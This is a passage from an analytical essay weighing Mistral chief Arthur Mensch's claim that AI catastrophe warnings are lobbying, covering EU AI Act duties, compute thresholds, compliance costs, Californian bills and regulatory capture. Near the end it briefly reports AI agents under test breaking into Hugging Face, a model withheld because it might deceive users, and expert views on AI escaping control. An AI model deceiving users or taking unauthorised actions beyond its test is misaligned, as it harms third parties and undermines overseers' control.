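Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties. During the negotiations the Spanish presidency suggested abolishing the open-source exemptions, according to Agence Europe, but negotiators kept a version of them. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. The copyright and training-data duties still apply, as they did in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). A model whose licence forbids commercial use doesn't qualify, which matters to Mistral because it has published some of its models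 under such licences.

The exemption does not apply at all to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate smaller models on other grounds, such as the number of business users. Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and attack. The Act's preamble lists loss of control and help with biological weapons among the risks, so the warnings Mensch dismisses did influence the law.

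A common rule of thumb makes it easy to see which models are over the line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is there because the computer needs about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it, so the developer has the extra duties even though the model is no larger and costs no more to run.

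O was wrong to tell the deputies that above a certain level of training compute "vous devez solliciter une autorisation" (you must apply for authorisation). Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is exceptionally harmless, but it doesn't need permission to train or release it. Europe didn't adopt an authorisation requirement, which would have been much closer to the licence Altman proposed in Washington. The Commission can, however, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model later.

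Mensch's fourth claim is that open-weight developers suffer most. This is wrong for models below the threshold, because the open-source exemption gives their developers fewer duties than closed competitors. The claim is more plausible above the threshold, where all developers have the same duties on paper but open-weight developers can't monitor or recall copies of their models.

### Who finds compliance expensive?

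Mensch told the deputies that regulation adds costs that only fairly solid companies can bear, so "l'existence d'une réglementation favorise les gros" (the existence of regulation favours the big ones). He gave the example of Mistral's five-person compliance team. He called this "jouable" (manageable) because Mistral was big enough, but said it would scare off a new entrepreneur.

Five people out of about 1,000 employees is 0.5% of the workforce. A start-up of 20 would use 5% of its staff if it hired one compliance officer, and 25% in the unlikely event that it needed five. Compliance clearly takes up a larger share of a small company's resources, and the Act's fines add to this effect. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore more than 3% of turnover for any company with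 a turnover below €500 million, although the Commission has to keep the actual fine proportionate.

The AI Act accounts for only part of this burden. According to the Assemblée nationale, Mensch described overlapping laws on personal data, copyright and AI, and his five people deal with all of them. He said the heaviest burden was Europe's lack of a single market, which obliges Mistral to set up new entities and learn new tax and employment rules in each country. American AI companies didn't cause that. A start-up of 20 people will usually build on somebody else's model, so most of the duties on general-purpose models will fall on the supplier. When the deputy Cyrielle Chatelain asked O which rules affected AI firms with one to ten employees, he said he didn't know the subject as a whole and called at least part of the Act "navigable".

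Small firms are unlikely to cross the systemic-risk threshold by accident. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 7 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million, not counting staff, data or failed experiments. A typical start-up can't afford this, but a well-funded one can, and Mistral could have paid for it from its first €105 million. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold, so the rule fell first on the leading American company. Because the threshold is fixed while training runs keep growing, it also reaches companies trying to catch up.

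Mensch also argued that companies need lobbyists to influence how new rules apply, that the Americans have many more of them in Brussels, and that the Americans win. The numbers support his second claim. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that technology companies and their associations, led by American giants, employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists there in 2025, up from 699 in 2023, and were spending €151 million a year. But Mistral was on the winning side of the best documented fight over general-purpose models, in 2023.

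### The code of practice and enforcement

The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Meta complained in a confidential paper in early 2025 that a draft was "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. When the Commission published the final code that July, Meta refused to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, and so did Mistral. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

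Mensch might point out that the companies with closed models signed while Meta, then the biggest American publisher of open weights, did not. But Mistral also publishes open weights, and it signed. It was among the first companies to say it would, a week after Mensch had joined other European chief executives in asking for a two-year pause in applying the Act. In October the Commission still said it wasn't considering a pause, according to Euronews (2025), but it was preparing a package to reduce the regulatory burden.

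The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The "omnibus" package deals mainly with other parts of the Act, above all with delaying the rules for high-risk uses. Governments hoped to finish it by 1 August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. In May, Chatelain and O already spoke as if the delay would happen, and O said he regretted it.

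One part of the omnibus does concern companies like Mistral and OpenAI, which run chatbots on their own models. In April the Council of the EU (2026) was still negotiating with Parliament over how to divide supervision of such systems between national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. One of Mensch's complaints to the deputies was that each of the 27 member states has its own enforcement body and some are more zealous than others. Giving the AI Office more of the supervision would help with that.

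## Are the warnings a lobbying strategy?

Some American AI companies have used warnings of catastrophe in their lobbying, and they benefit from the fear in other ways. But they did not invent that fear, and people with no AI company to protect share it. Most of the big companies have also opposed the kind of binding rules that Mensch thinks they want. His accusation fits Anthropic better than OpenAI, though it doesn't fit either company very well.

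### What each explanation predicts

If the warnings are only a strategy, we would expect the companies to press for binding rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. We would also expect experts with no stake in them not to share the companies' stated fear of catastrophe, and the companies not to lose money because of it unless they gain something more valuable in return. If the executives are sincere, we would expect them to support rules that bind their own companies and sometimes hold back a product, and we would expect at least some outsiders to agree with them.

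The explanation that the companies act from both belief and self-interest is harder to test, because it is compatible with almost anything they do. If the warnings are "distraction tactics", as Mensch charges, a company would talk about extinction while resisting rules on the products it sells now. A company trying to block its rivals would do nearly the opposite, so evidence against one version of the accusation can be evidence for the other.

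### Others who make the accusation

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made almost exactly Mensch's accusation in autumn 2023. According to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023), he said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He called this fear a weapon for lobbyists. He was particularly worried about compulsory licences for AI, though SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he told the same interviewer he favoured "thoughtful regulation".

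Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, agreed with Ng and warned that a few companies would control AI if their attempt at regulatory capture succeeded. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that big technology companies used to promote their products. Emily Bender, an academic at the University of Washington, says the companies' alarms draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

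American officials have made the same accusation. David Sacks, a venture investor who was President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs his council on science and technology, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and Amodei called on the industry to slow down. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". Constantin quotes him telling technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic", and adds that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering.

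Several of these critics have interests of their own. LeCun worked for the biggest American publisher of open weights, and Ng and Sacks invest in technology companies. Whittaker and Bender don't sell AI models, so the accusation has supporters outside the industry, as the fear of catastrophe does. But all of them infer the companies' motive from who stands to gain, which is weaker evidence than a memo or a witness.

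### What researchers have found about capture

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what capture would look like in American AI policy, which companies were influencing the process, and how. The most common method was agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means influencing which problems politicians discuss. Advocacy came up in 13 interviews, capturing academics in 10 and managing information in 9.

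These answers support Mensch's suspicion that companies steer the conversation. But the experts mainly worried that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others, rather than rules so strict that only the largest companies could survive them. The 17 interviews show what informed people believe about lobbying but don't measure its effects.

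Legal scholarship explains why the AI industry is prone to regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that public anxiety about AI pushes lawmakers to act quickly, and that they rely on the dominant companies for expertise they lack. Drawing on work by the philosopher Thomas Metcalf, it points to rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. None of this requires a company to lie, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also grants that capture "need not be a corrupt" process.

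### What the companies asked for in America

California's SB 1047 is the best test of whether the companies wanted binding rules about catastrophe. The state legislature passed the bill in August 2024. It covered models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the models they controlled, and hire outside auditors, and they could have been sued if their failure to take reasonable care led to a catastrophe. A developer would also have stayed responsible for versions modified by others, unless the modification was very expensive. That provision was a particular problem for companies that publish their models' weights.

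OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for changes, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company said it wasn't certain. Musk, the owner of xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

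Mensch has a good answer to this. The bill exempted anyone who couldn't afford a $100 million training run, so it gave big companies little chance to raise their small rivals' costs. A company that cared only about its competitive position would oppose such a bill and support one that hit small rivals harder. But the bill did burden large open-weight developers more than closed ones, and OpenAI and Google, whose best models were closed, still opposed it, as Meta did.

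OpenAI has since moved further from licensing. In May 2025, two years after proposing a licensing agency, Altman told the Senate that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a model's release. OpenAI also asked the White House that spring to shield AI companies from state laws. Together with its efforts in Brussels to keep its models out of the high-risk category, this looks much more like an attempt to avoid regulation than to have it imposed on others. It is, however, consistent with the distraction version of the claim.

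Mensch's claim fits Anthropic better. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian bill that Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic already published such a plan, so complying would cost it less than a competitor without one. Anthropic also gave $20 million in early 2026 to a political group that supports AI regulation. OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 and asked California to accept compliance with the European code of practice, or an agreement with a federal agency, in place of the state's own requirements.

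SB 53 would do little to cement a monopoly. Its main duties apply only to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million, so the rivals it burdens are companies like Meta and Google. Mistral may soon earn that much, but it would then have to publish documents similar to those the European code requires of it, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the organisations that evaluate models would not have needed a licence. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise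 enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Anthropic privately drafted a law that would govern it, which is the kind of conduct that worries people about regulatory capture. Yet safety advocates attacked the draft for being weaker than the main bill already before Congress. If Anthropic had wanted to use fear to shut out competitors, it would have had little reason to write a law that made dangerous models so hard to block. The draft fits the experts' worry about weak regulation better than Mensch's worry about monopolies.

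### People with no AI company to protect

The fear of AI catastrophe is much older than the US AI companies. In 1965 the British statistician Irving John Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". *La dernière invention ?*, a newsletter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, notes that he called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He also wrote that human survival depended on building one early. When he reread this in 1998, he replaced "survival" with "extinction" because he feared that rivalry between nations would stop people from keeping the machines under control.

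Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was announced, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A week later he called for governments to regulate it. He may already have been thinking of starting a laboratory, but he had no models to sell or rivals to hold back. The warnings could still have become useful to OpenAI since then, so the posts are better evidence of where the warnings came from than of how the company uses them today.

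Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng in 2023 that one fact did not fit the "conspiracy theory": "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." *Et si le monde se portait mieux sans IA ?* (Loupia, 2026) reports that he was still worried in November 2026, when he predicted an AI "Chernobyl" that year or the next, meaning a huge failure of the electricity or banking system, and wanted models checked before their release. Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI (Bengio, 2025, *The future of AI*, title page). Both men supported SB 1047 while OpenAI and Google opposed it.

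In reply to Hinton, LeCun said that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban open research. In Yandle's terms, they would be the Baptists, sincere people whose campaign benefits the bootleggers. On this account, companies exploit the fear, but it is not merely a product of their marketing. The scientists may not be entirely disinterested either, since LawZero needs donors and alarming predictions bring attention. But these incentives are small compared with those of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and neither man would gain from a rule that kept Mistral out of the market.

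On 8 June 2026 the French institute Ifri hosted Mensch and Hinton for a public dialogue, *AI and Systemic Risks*. Two days later franceinfo published Mensch's remarks about "fear marketing". His best documented accusations are all aimed at companies or unnamed competitors, and they don't explain why Hinton, a retired scientist, gives much the same warnings.

Safety advocates also attack the companies whose interests they supposedly serve. The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction that Altman and Amodei signed, organised another statement in November 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Over 1,000 people had signed within a week. Advocates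 can help a company they oppose, so their hostility doesn't prove that Anthropic gains nothing from their campaign, but it does make it hard to believe that Anthropic is running it.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the story that the warnings are a "psyop". He accepts that well-funded groups also spread the warnings and that they deserve scepticism.

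### Have the companies accepted losses?

OpenAI gave up sales of a finished model in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. But the lost sales were limited, because the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A delay can also pay for itself, because it shows customers and regulators that OpenAI applies its standards, and because releasing a model that deceives its users could have cost the company far more. A careful company would have made the same decision even if it didn't believe AI could cause human extinction.

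Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, which was one of the main complaints in the November statement. It has since said that the world should have a way to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Puel (2026) reported a further appeal from Amodei in December in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*. CeSIA observed in June that Anthropic and OpenAI are both continuing work that they say they may need to stop.

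In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return, and to rely on product liability rather than an approval system, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The companies can answer that if one of them stops, the others will overtake it, so only a common rule would make anyone safer. This argument is reasonable, but it is also convenient for the companies, because it lets each of them warn of disaster and keep selling until everyone else agrees to stop. Mensch might object to Sacks's proposal too, since liability can be hard on open-weight developers.

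A company that promotes its product by calling it dangerous also risks losing money, because governments may believe the warning and restrict the product. In June 2026, CeSIA noted, Washington had restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic was negotiating to restore access.

### Are the extreme risks "science fiction"?

Mensch called the extreme risks "still science fiction" in February 2026, at the summit for which more than 100 experts, with Bengio as chair, had just prepared the International AI Safety Report 2026. They concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Experts disagreed widely about how likely such an escape was. It was therefore defensible for Mensch to say that loss of control was not yet possible, but calling it "science fiction"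 dismissed a danger that the report treated as an open scientific question.

His argument was weaker on biological weapons. According to the report, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That is a modest finding, and it led the companies to spend money on safeguards, although someone who distrusts the companies may also distrust their tests.

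The report also considered what would happen if AI sped up AI research. In a passage that CeSIA quotes, it said that if each advance made the next one easier, "decades' worth of expected progress could happen in just a few years". CeSIA admits that companies have an obvious interest in suggesting that they are close to this point, since they would lose part of their value if investors doubted it. It asks whether this makes their statements mere "fear marketing", and answers that most scientists find the scenario at least plausible.

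In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, Pajot (2026) mainly blames OpenAI's deficient security settings and accuses the company of shifting responsibility onto the technology. He warns that the resulting calls for regulation could lead to regulatory capture. His criticism of OpenAI is close to Mensch's charge of negligence, and both men may well be right about the settings.

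The break-in shows that agents can take serious, unauthorised actions against an organisation that had no part in the test, and that a leading company can fail to contain them. It doesn't show that AI could cause human extinction, which would also require AI systems to keep operating while people tried to stop them, obtain resources on a large scale, and be capable of killing or permanently overpowering everyone. But the company's carelessness isn't reassuring, because people who fear losing control of AI generally expect careless companies to contribute to it.

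### Why a motive doesn't refute a warning

Showing that someone profits from a claim is a reason to stop relying on their word. It is not a reason to believe the opposite. Probability makes the difference clear:

odds after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the risk is real ÷ chance of it if the risk is not)

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that some catastrophic risk is real. If a company would warn of it whether or not it was real, the warning gives you no reason to raise or lower that estimate. But suppose a scientist with no stake would be three times as likely to warn you if the risk was real than if it wasn't. That scientist's warning should raise your odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. The numbers are invented, but they show why Hinton's opinion should count for more than Altman's, and why proving that Altman was cynical would not be a reason to dismiss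 Hinton.

Mensch's denials need the same scrutiny, because fear of open-weight models is bad for Mistral's business. Andreessen Horowitz, one of Mistral's investors, opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 it joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in funding Leading the Future, a political campaign of more than $100 million against strict AI laws. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because of Anthropic's interests should also dismiss Mensch's reassurances because of Mistral's, and would then have to judge the risks from the technical evidence.

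Executives who warn of catastrophe may be both sincere and self-interested. People who thought powerful AI was close and dangerous were unusually likely to start companies to build it, because they believed it was coming anyway and that they would be more careful than others. The same belief then attracted investors, recruits and invitations from heads of government, so they had little reason to examine it sceptically, or to notice when a rule they thought necessary also suited them. Such an executive can be sincere about the danger and still be a poor judge of which rules would reduce it.
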